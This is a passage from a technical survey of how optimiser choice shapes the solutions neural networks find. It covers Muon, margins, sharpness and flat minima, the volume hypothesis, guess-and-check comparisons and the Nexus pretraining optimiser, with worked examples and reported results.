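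On separable data the gradient shrinks towards zero. Once its norm is much smaller than the stabiliser, dividing the gradient by their sum no longer scales it to a standard size, and the singular values that enter the polynomial are tiny. For tiny $s$, the polynomial effectively multiplies $s$ by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. The update is then nearly proportional to the gradient. Wu and colleagues show that the remaining deviations from gradient descent have a finite sum, which does not affect the final direction of the weights because the weights grow without limit.

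Setting the stabiliser to zero does not restore the spectral bias. In the 2 × 2 example, five rounds of the polynomial produce diagonal weights in the ratio 0.62 to 1, whereas gradient descent gives 2 to 1 and exact Muon gives 1 to 1. The polynomial quickly pushes singular values into a range around 1 but does not make them equal, and here the originally larger one ends up smaller. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral bias with a slower polynomial, $\frac32 s - \frac12 s^3$, by increasing the number of rounds during training, reaching 69 per update by step one million.

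The proof describes a stage that ordinary training may never reach. With the default settings, the update becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about $10^{-9}$, though the condition for the exponential loss is far milder. In the experiments on the 2 × 2 example, the change to the Frobenius direction happened earlier with a larger stabiliser. Before this change, the approximate orthogonalisation still shapes the weights. The theorem shows that the spectral bias of exact Muon does not automatically carry over to the usual implementation, but it does not show that a trained language model has the bias of gradient descent.

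### Small batches

Computing the gradient on a small batch does not change the bias of ordinary gradient descent, because the batch gradients average to the full gradient. But the signs of the batch gradients do not average to the sign of the full gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two training inputs. One version has (1, −0.5) with label +1 and (0.5, −1) with label −1. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and sign descent on the full gradient finds that direction. With one example at a time, the first example always moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second along (−1, 1). If the weights start at zero, they stay on the line through (1, −1), where both inputs have the same score, so sign descent without momentum cannot classify both correctly with any step sizes.

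Momentum helps because it averages gradients before the optimiser takes their signs or orthogonalises them. Li and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the margin then approaches at least

$$\gamma - 2(1-\beta)\,m(m^2-1)\,B,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible margin, $\beta$ is the momentum parameter, $m$ is the number of batches in one pass through the data, and $B$ bounds the size of the inputs. Since $\gamma$ is at most $2B$, a run with ten batches per pass needs $\beta$ above about 0.999 for this guarantee to be positive. The requirement seems pessimistic. In an experiment with 200 examples in ten batches, normalised gradient descent approached the largest Euclidean margin with $\beta = 0.99$, whereas $\beta = 0.5$ helped only partly.

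Another remedy is variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the pass. This recovers the exact full-batch margin for any batch size, though the proven rate is slower. With neither remedy, training on one example at a time can have a different bias. Li and colleagues analysed a data set in which each input lies along the axis of its own class. The weights converged to a direction that depended on the number of examples in each class and not on the lengths of the inputs. The full-batch solution instead depends on the examples that are hardest to separate.

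### When a known bias helps

Most of these margin theorems describe the limit of endless training on separable data. Text is not separable, because the same context can have different continuations. For a linear model on non-separable data, the logistic loss usually has a single minimiser, and all optimisers that reach it return the same model, though they can return different models if training stops early. On separable data, the starting point may still affect which solution is selected at any loss that training reaches in practice. Vardi describes this for classifiers with the squared parameters used above, or deeper versions of them. Endless training would favour sparse weights, but large initial parameters lead to a Euclidean bias if training stops at a loss of, say, $10^{-10}$.

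Knowing the margin that an optimiser favours can also lead to a guarantee for new data. For linear classifiers with margin $\gamma$ on inputs of length at most 1, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, regardless of the number of weights. A largest possible margin of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 examples, while one of 0.001 requires on the order of a million. Maximising the margin is of little use in the second case without that much data. Gradient descent is slow to approach the largest margin on all the examples, but Ohad Shamir proved that it reaches a good margin on most of them long before that. For networks, Vardi notes that it is unclear whether the known margin bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation in practice.

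Whether an optimiser's bias is useful depends on the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Suppose there are 100 examples with 1,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and the output exactly equals one of the features. As in the double-descent example, gradient descent from zero misses 90% of the signal on average. Greedy coordinate descent starts with the feature most closely related to the output, measured by multiplying the feature by the output in each example and summing the products. This sum is about 100 for the true feature and typically about 35 for the largest of the others, so greedy descent picks the true feature at the first step and ends with no error.

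Suppose instead that the output depends on all 1,000 features, with true weights drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The smallest-norm fit is then the average of all the weight vectors consistent with the data, weighted by their probability. Gradient descent finds this fit, so no other method has a lower expected squared error, although it still misses 90% of the signal. Coordinate descent does worse. Both optimisers reach zero training loss on both problems, so a developer needs knowledge of the problem or a test on held-out data to choose between them.

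## Flat minima and random search as explanations

The results on norms and margins mostly describe linear models or training with very small steps. Researchers have proposed two other explanations for why ordinary networks generalise. One is that optimisers favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and that flat minima generalise well. The other is that most weight settings that fit the data generalise well, so the choice of optimiser matters little.

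### Sharpness and the step size

The *sharpness* of a network is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. A flat minimum has low sharpness.

The step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can reach. Suppose there is one weight $w$ and the loss is $\frac{s}{2}w^2$, which has curvature $s$ everywhere. The gradient is $sw$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

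$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta s)\,w_t.$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1 - \eta s$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $s < 2/\eta$, or $s < 20$ when $\eta = 0.1$. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it, while at 25 each step increases the distance by half. With several weights, the same condition applies separately to each principal direction of curvature, so a single direction that is too sharp prevents convergence. Any smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to a minimum, so from almost every starting point gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

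The earlier model $f(x) = abx$, with the single training example $x = y = 1$, shows where it goes instead. The squared loss is $r^2$, where $r = ab - 1$, and the sharpness at an exact fit is $2(a^2 + b^2)$. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the weights, $b^2 - a^2$, to

$$(1 - 4\eta^2 r^2)(b^2 - a^2).$$

Extremely small steps leave the imbalance almost unchanged. Larger steps reduce it when they overshoot in either direction, and the exact fits with less imbalance are flatter. From $a = 0.2$ and $b = 3.3$, extremely small steps lead to the weights (0.30, 3.31), where the sharpness is 22.1. That point is unstable with $\eta = 0.1$, and at this step size the loss rises from 0.12 to 0.78 as the weights swing back and forth, then falls to zero at (0.34, 2.93), where the sharpness is 17.4. Both pairs of weights define the same function, so the flatter minimum gives no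 better predictions.

### The edge of stability, small batches and SAM

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks often runs at this limit, in a phase they named the *edge of stability*. According to the summary in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025), the sharpness rises during training until it exceeds $2/\eta$, then stays around or slightly above that value. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods, faster than it would with steps small enough to remain stable. If training ends during or soon after this phase, the final sharpness is close to $2/\eta$, so doubling the step size roughly halves the sharpness.

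Small batches make the limit stricter. Suppose a minimum fits every example exactly, and in one direction half the examples have a curvature of 30 and the rest have none. The average is 15, so full-batch gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ converges. SGD on one example at a time multiplies the distance by −2 for examples from the curved half and leaves it unchanged for the others, so it moves away. In general, if the curvature has mean $s$ and variance $v$ across examples, and each batch contains $B$ examples drawn at random, the mean squared distance shrinks only if

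$$s + \frac{v}{Bs} < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

In this example $v$ is 225, so each batch needs at least four examples. With smaller batches, SGD favours minima that are flatter or that have similar curvature on every example.

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method by Foret and colleagues, searches for flat minima explicitly. It replaces the training loss with the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

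$$\min_w \max_{\|e\| \le \rho} \hat R_n(w + e).$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step. In the quadratic example, the SAM objective at the minimum is $s\rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, this is 0.1 at a curvature of 20 and 0.01 at a curvature of 2, while the ordinary training loss is zero in both cases.

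### Why flat minima might generalise better

The simplest argument is that the population risk has roughly the same shape as the training loss, but with its minimum in a slightly different place. If the two minima in the quadratic example are 0.1 apart, the trained model has an excess risk of 0.1 at a curvature of 20 but only 0.01 at a curvature of 2. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum also changes the loss little, so the network has a shorter description, which is why PAC-Bayes bounds can be small for such networks. In classification, small changes to the weights move the decision boundary, so if the training loss stays low after such changes, the boundary is unlikely to pass close to the training examples.

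Some experiments support the flat-minima explanation. *Local entropy* measures how much of the weight space around a network has a low training loss. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reports that local entropy predicts generalisation well in both shallow and deep networks. Keskar and colleagues found that small batches lead to flatter minima with lower test error than large batches do.

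A serious objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that rescaling the layers of a network whose hidden units output $\max(0, z)$ can greatly change the sharpness without changing any prediction, as with the weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) in the $abx$ model. Any function such a network can compute therefore has arbitrarily sharp versions, including those that generalise well, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a function predicts.

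One reply is to measure changes to the weights relative to their size. Raising both $a$ and $b$ by 1% has the same effect on the prediction at (1, 1) as at (0.1, 10), so a relative measure assigns the two points the same sharpness. This solves the rescaling problem but does not show that flatter minima generalise better. Matveev and colleagues cite studies that found little correlation between test error and sharpness, even with relative measures. In several cases the sharper minima generalised better.

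A second reply is that training does not reach the artificially rescaled parameter settings. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent cannot settle at (0.1, 10), where the sharpness is about 200. But among the minima that an optimiser finds, flatness may only indicate how the model was trained. A larger step size could lower both the sharpness and the test error without the lower sharpness causing the lower error. In matrix regression, Ding and colleagues found that the flattest exact fits lie close to those with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which are already known to recover low-rank matrices well. Flat minima may therefore succeed on that problem because of their low norm.

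### Sharp minima that generalise

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks that differ in what they compute, so their result does not depend on rescaling. They measured *basin volume*, the size of the region around a minimum where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1, and called minima with a small volume sharp. They moved each trained network's weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and recorded the distance $r$ at which the loss crossed the threshold. With $n$ parameters the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$, so with 100,000 parameters a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about $10^{432}$ times the volume. The average depends almost entirely on the largest of the 500 distances, and the method misses any part of the region that a straight line from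 the centre cannot reach without leaving the region. But the differences they found on images were usually much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

One experiment compared a network trained on 60 handwritten digits from MNIST with others trained on more of the dataset, up to all 60,000 images. It measured the volume of each minimum using the loss on only those 60 digits, which all the networks fit. The network trained on only the 60 digits had the largest volume and the worst test accuracy, about 68%, while the one trained on all the data had a much smaller volume and about 98% accuracy. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

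So at the same low training loss, a much sharper minimum can generalise far better. But training on only 60 digits would practically never find that minimum, because the other 59,940 labels provided the information needed to find it. Most sharp minima also generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the resulting minima had smaller volumes than those from the same amount of correctly labelled data, and they generalised badly. Among minima that an optimiser found from the same data, flatter ones tended to do better. SAM's minima had larger volumes than AdamW's and usually slightly higher accuracy, for example 97.8% compared with 97.7% on the full MNIST data.

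Flatness can also decrease within one training run while accuracy improves. In arithmetic modulo 97, a network can fit its training examples early but only much later answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as *grokking*. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes, training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose greatly and the volume shrank steadily. Other researchers have found that the final networks in such experiments use a simple procedure based on the cyclic structure of the problem. A network can therefore use a simple procedure and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights.

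### Low norm or low sharpness

The step size used in gradient descent affects which solution it reaches. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent from the same small starting weights to the same training loss, changing only the step size. Below a critical step size, the final norm and sharpness were almost constant. The critical value is about $2/s$, where $s$ is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. Above it, larger steps led to lower sharpness but generally a larger norm. The pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with either squared or cross-entropy loss.

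They also analysed a model with squared weights, $w_1^2x_1 + w_2^2x_2$, trained on one example. In the earlier example, the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5, so an exact fit requires the coefficients $c_j = w_j^2$ to satisfy $c_1 + 2c_2 = 5$. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at an exact fit is $4(c_1 + 4c_2) = 20 + 8c_2$, and the squared norm of the weights is $c_1 + c_2 = 5 - c_2$, so lowering one raises the other. The last column assumes that the true coefficients are (1, 2) and that new inputs have independent features with mean 0 and variance 1.

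| Coefficients | Squared norm | Sharpness | Step size must be below | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | **2.5** | 40 | 0.050 | 1.25 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 36 | 0.056 | **0** |
| (5, 0) | 5 | **20** | 0.100 | 20 |

Neither the smallest-norm solution nor the lowest-sharpness solution gives the best predictions. Gradient descent with very small steps and small starting weights ends near the smallest-norm solution. A slightly larger step makes that solution unstable and can move the result towards the lowest-sharpness one. Matveev and colleagues prove that with positive inputs, the smallest-norm solution puts all the weight on the largest feature, while the lowest-sharpness solution puts it all on the smallest. In a similar classification problem, the lowest-sharpness solution generalised better than the smallest-norm one, so which is better depends on the problem.

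In the network experiments, the small steps that produced the lowest norms never led to the lowest test error. An intermediate step size was best in some settings, such as 5,000 MNIST images with squared loss, but not in others, such as 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Because the experiments compare solutions at the same training loss, they show that step size affects generalisation, but the effect may come from properties of the network other than norm and sharpness that also change with step size. The experiments also leave out momentum and small batches, which most training uses.

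### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* predicts that a network drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data would generalise about as well as one trained with SGD, because good solutions take up most of that space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a related claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different regions mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. One claim can hold without the other. Fan and colleagues found that training on 60 digits leads to large-volume minima, as the related claim predicts, but those minima generalised poorly.

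The hypothesis cannot hold for every learning problem, since in Burla and Livni's convex counterexample every near-minimiser generalises badly. The argument for it in neural networks is that random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. Suppose a random network computes the true function with probability $p$. Drawing random networks until one fits the data will then, with high probability, take at most a small multiple of $1/p$ draws. The draws do not depend on the training data, so the union bound for finite classes applies to them, and the number of examples needed grows with $\ln(1/p)$ instead of the number of parameters. If $p = 2^{-100}$, about 1,500 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. This explains why a random fit could generalise, but the search would take about $10^{30}$ draws, which makes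 it impractical for training.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) notes that, on this account, the preference for simple functions is what matters, and the large volume follows from it. Whether a solution generalises also depends on the true function, so the training set and architecture alone cannot determine which volume is "good".

### Guess and check

An early version of the idea came from comparing optimisers. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two others, and all of them generalised far better than a linear model. The results suggest that the cause is something the methods have in common. It may still be a bias of the optimisers, because all 13 reduced the loss step by step from a starting point.

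In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested a *guess-and-check* procedure that draws every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network labels every training example correctly. On two-class problems, they found that these random networks had about the same test error as networks trained with SGD when both had the same training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

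Guess-and-check works only on tiny data sets. A classifier that labels inputs by coin toss gets all 16 labels right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and all 32 right once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the match depended on how SGD was initialised. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, using 16 examples.

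| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its scores are large too. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss and the gradient are close to zero, and SGD practically stops with some examples still near the decision boundary. The scale makes no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive number does not change any predicted label.

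Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every example, yet further training improved almost all of them, so most exact fits in this experiment were clearly worse than the ones SGD reaches. A random network that fits 16 images was wrong 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing and about 4% for well-initialised SGD, so both the architecture and the optimiser contributed to the result.

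Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD but not with guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. The experiments used at most 32 training examples, so they cannot show whether guess-and-check would match SGD's accuracy on larger data sets.

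### A case that allows proofs

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. The model is a product of weight matrices, and the learner must recover a whole matrix from partial measurements. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors become wider and better as the number of factors increases. They also prove that it generalises worse than gradient descent when the factors are wide.

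Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 below the 1, and have to predict the fourth. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are proportional, so the fourth entry is 6.

Each entry in the product of a random 2 × $k$ matrix and a random $k$ × 2 matrix is a sum of $k$ random terms, and for large $k$ the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. If three entries are known, a random product that matches them therefore predicts the fourth no better than a guess made without data. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank solutions to such problems, and in these the fourth entry does depend on the known three.

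When many random 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices are multiplied together, the ratio of the product's larger singular value to its smaller one roughly doubles with each extra factor. After ten factors the ratio is typically around 1,000, so the product is nearly rank one, and a random fit usually predicts a value close to 6. Depth helps in this case because the true matrix also has low rank. If the true matrix had full rank, the same preference for low rank would lead to a wrong answer.

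### Counting networks with more training data

Other experiments support the volume hypothesis. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes for a small network that separates points on spirals, and found that the most common settings with a very low training loss had very high test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to several tasks and found that, at a given low training loss, the most common networks generalised as well as those trained with SGD, or better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

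Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues had used more training data than Peleg and Hein, and tested whether this explains the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite ($2^{75{,}958}$ for their basic convolutional network). They aimed to find how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

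Random sampling would almost never find an exact fit, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It keeps a running estimate $g$ of the number of networks in each group, where a group contains the networks with the same training accuracy and nearly the same test accuracy.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, to propose a new network.
2. Accept the new network with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, where the two values are the estimates for the current and proposed groups. Otherwise keep the current network.
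3. Multiply the estimate for the group that the search is now in by a factor $f$, which makes the search less likely to return there.
4. When the search has visited all the groups about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root and continue, until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

If one group contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, an unweighted search visits it about 1,000 times as often. The visits even out only when the estimate for the larger group is also about 1,000 times the estimate for the smaller one, so the final estimates give the groups' relative sizes. The longest run took 645 hours.

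Pakman and colleagues then compared the most common test accuracy among exact fits with the accuracy of gradient training for the same binary networks. They tested three architectures on two data sets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The middle columns below are for the basic network on MNIST. The last two columns give the average lead of gradient training over random fits, in percentage points, across all six combinations of architecture and data set.

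| Training images | Random fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training | Average lead, full batch | Average lead, mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 27 | 23 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 14 | 10 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 11 | 8 |

The lead more than halved as the data set grew from 30 to 600 images, and exact fits differed less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data set grows.

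Their data support a weaker conclusion. Gradient training was still ahead in every case, by at least five percentage points, and its lead grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the 12 comparisons. This lead also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With the basic network on MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether the optimiser's advantage shrinks with more images therefore depends on the data set and on how the advantage is measured.

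The disagreement may come from how the networks were selected as well as from data set size. Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss, whereas guess-and-check accepts any network that gets every label right. When the weights are limited in size, requiring a very low loss excludes networks that only just classify the examples correctly, and these may generalise worst. Varying the selection rule and the amount of data separately could distinguish these explanations.

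The effects of width and depth on random fits also differ from study to study:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein: two classes, at most 32 examples | little change | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues: matrix factorisation | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues: binary weights, ten classes, 30 to 600 examples | slightly better in five of six cases | mixed |

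Such differences make it risky to extrapolate from these experiments to large networks. Guess-and-check is also impractical on all 60,000 MNIST images, because a network that assigned the ten labels at random would fit them all with probability $10^{-60{,}000}$. Fan and colleagues could use all the images because their method measures the region around a network that training has already found. But it does not measure how many other such regions exist, so it cannot determine how well a typical exact fit would generalise.

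## Networks trained to the same loss by different optimisers

Researchers can test whether the optimiser matters by training one architecture to the same loss with different optimisers, then checking whether the resulting networks differ in any other way. This is a more direct test than random search.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Changing the initial weights or the order of the examples can change the final network even when the optimiser stays the same. A fair comparison therefore starts both optimisers from the same weights, uses the same data in the same order, and repeats the experiment with several random seeds. Each optimiser also needs its own tuning, because a learning rate that suits Adam may be far too small for Muon. Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, followed such a protocol for Mamba-2, a language model architecture that carries a running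 state through the text instead of using attention. They trained 130-million-parameter models with AdamW alone or with Muon on some of the matrices, using the same seeds, data splits and number of tokens. They chose each optimiser's learning rate in short trial runs, which they excluded from the results.

Training with each optimiser on the same amount of text shows which one reaches a lower loss. It can't show whether the optimisers find different kinds of solutions, because a model with a lower loss usually does better on other measures too. To test this, researchers can stop each run at the same loss, or plot another measure against the loss throughout training and see whether the curves coincide. With both methods, the learning rate may also differ between the runs being compared, because a run that stops halfway still has a high rate, while a slower run that reaches the same loss at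 its end has already lowered its rate.

Networks with the same loss can still behave differently. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from a small recurrent network that remembers three bits and moved its weights in directions that barely changed its outputs, correcting any drift. The networks they reached still solved the task more than 99.9% of the time, but one lost its memory over long delays and another recovered poorly when its internal state was disturbed. Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for unusual networks, so this does not show that ordinary optimisers find them.

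### Early evidence

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Ashia Wilson and colleagues, 2017) gives a problem where Adam and gradient descent both fit the training data but only gradient descent generalises. Each example has one coordinate equal to its label (+1 or −1) and two coordinates that are always 1. It also has its own coordinates, one if its label is +1 and five if it is −1, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others.

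Suppose 60 of 100 training labels are +1. Adam without its small constant $\epsilon$ behaves like sign descent here, so every weight it changes ends up at 1/4 or −1/4, and the model fits all 100 labels exactly. The private coordinates of a new example have zero weight, so the model's output is $(y+2)/4$, where $y$ is the true label. This is 0.75 when $y$ is +1 and 0.25 when $y$ is −1, so the model always predicts +1. It is wrong on 40% of new examples if their labels have the same proportions as the training labels. Gradient descent puts a weight of 0.97 on the coordinate that contains the label and about 0.01 on each of the constant ones, and it makes no errors on new examples.

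Wilson and colleagues also found that adaptive methods generalised worse than SGD on several deep networks, even when they fitted the training data better.

Hong Liu and colleagues' *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) describes three ways to produce language models with the same pretraining loss but different performance on later tasks: continuing to train after the loss has stopped falling, using a larger model, and changing the training algorithm. Flatter solutions tended to perform better on those tasks. The experiments used masked language models, which fill in missing words, and simplified data sets, so it was unclear how far the results applied to large models that predict the next token.

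### Forgetting and sparsity in small networks

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. In their view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of those functions the network can reach through training. A developer could therefore choose an optimiser to obtain a particular property in the trained network, even if that optimiser is slower.

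One such property is sparsity. If the optimiser multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's absolute value, small weights barely move, and training mostly changes the few weights that are already growing. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 5, ordinary gradient descent ends at (1.00, 2.00) when both weights start at 0.01. Multiplying each gradient by the absolute value of its weight, with very small steps, leads from the same start to (0.16, 2.42). Squared parameters gave the same result, but here only the optimiser changes.

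Their other example is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities while it learns something new. Adam scales the gradient of each weight separately. Shampoo, an older relative of Muon, multiplies each weight matrix's gradient by matrices built from past gradients, which account for how the weights affect one another. Pascanu and colleagues expect Shampoo to avoid unnecessary movement of the weights, so that each task takes up fewer dimensions of the network's internal representation and interferes less with the others.

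In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Every optimiser started from the same weights and was tuned separately. After the third version, the network trained with Shampoo had a higher average test accuracy across all three than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and its representation had fewer significant dimensions. In another experiment, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, whereas with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

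Neither experiment compares optimisers at the same training loss. In the experiment with rearranged pixels, each run moved to the next task when its test error on the current one was lowest, which can happen at different training losses. A run that stops early has usually changed its weights less, and it may forget less for that reason alone. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method. The results are evidence that the choice of optimiser affects forgetting in practice, but they do not isolate its effect at a given loss.

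SGD and L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, also reach different weights. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts per optimiser and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. With early stopping, the two methods had similar test losses. When training continued, L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD, but its test loss rose sharply in three of the four networks. They also looked for curved, low-loss paths between pairs of solutions. The loss rose further along the paths between L-BFGS solutions than along those between SGD solutions, except in the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

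Batch size may explain some of this, because SGD used 64 images per step and L-BFGS used the whole training set. Two sets of weights can also define the same function even when there is a barrier between them. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, but the loss can rise on a path from one arrangement to the other.

### Nexus

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, report a difference between large language models with almost equal pretraining loss. They measured this loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training data, so any difference between the models must appear on other kinds of text.

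Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own ideal weights. The weights that minimise the average loss may be close to all of these ideals or far from most of them. For a simple version with one weight, let source $k$ have the loss $(\theta - \theta_k)^2 + c$, where the ideals $\theta_k$ are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. With $K$ sources, the minimiser of the average has expected losses of

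$$c + \sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) \;\text{ on the training sources}, \qquad c + \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{K}\Big) \;\text{ on a new one}.$$

With two sources, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 0$ give a training loss of 0.5 and a loss of 1.5 on a new source. Moving the ideals closer together, with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $c = 0.45$, gives the same training loss but a loss of 0.6 on a new source. This advantage shrinks as the number of sources grows. With 50 sources and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the loss on a new source is only 0.04 higher than on the training sources. The calculation assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training sources.

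Nexus tries to bring the ideals together by making gradients from different batches point in similar directions. It makes a temporary copy of the model and takes one small gradient step on the copy for each of several batches. It then passes the total movement to AdamW in place of the gradient. Suppose there are two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the step size is $\gamma$. Nexus computes the second gradient after taking the first step, so it obtains approximately $g_2 - \gamma H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is $-\gamma$ times

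$$g_1 + g_2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

This movement lowers both losses and increases $g_1 \cdot g_2$, which is large when a step that helps one batch also helps the other. But an optimiser can increase this product just by making the gradients longer, and in tests this slowed pretraining badly. Nexus therefore divides each gradient by its length, so that only the angle between them matters. It needs no more gradient computations than ordinary training, but it has to store the copy.

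Chen and colleagues compared Nexus with plain AdamW under the same settings. The table gives their results for models with about three billion parameters, with AdamW before each arrow and Nexus after it. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The last column averages eight benchmarks. The main run kept the learning rate constant until near the end, then lowered it, while the cosine schedule lowered it gradually.

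| Run | Pretraining loss | Loss on other text | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1.606 → 1.602 | 1.302 → 1.290 | 44 → 59 | 32 → 40 | 37.1 → 40.3 |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591 → 1.588 | 1.293 → 1.281 | 54 → 62 | 33 → 33 | 38.0 → 41.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 1.526 → 1.528 | 1.255 → 1.250 | 60 → 59 | 32 → 41 | 41.0 → 43.4 |

The average improved in all three runs and at every model size, by 0.8 points at 130 million parameters and by more as the models grew. The 15-point gain on GSM8K is much less reliable, since it became a one-point drop under the cosine schedule. The model's loss on GSM8K text fell more in that run than in the main one, so accuracy is a noisy measure of what Nexus changes.

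The measurements only partly support the proposed mechanism. A larger step on the temporary copy made the gradients even more similar, but it raised the pretraining loss to 1.622 and cut the average score to 37.7%. In the main run, the similarity between pretraining gradients and GSM8K gradients fell from 0.037 to 0.033, even though accuracy rose most on that benchmark.

Another possible explanation is that Nexus acts like a changed data mixture, favouring scarce or difficult subjects without anyone adjusting the proportions. Chen and colleagues conclude this from an experiment in which they raised the share of mathematics in the training data from 10% to 70%. Nexus's advantage on mathematics shrank, while its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points.

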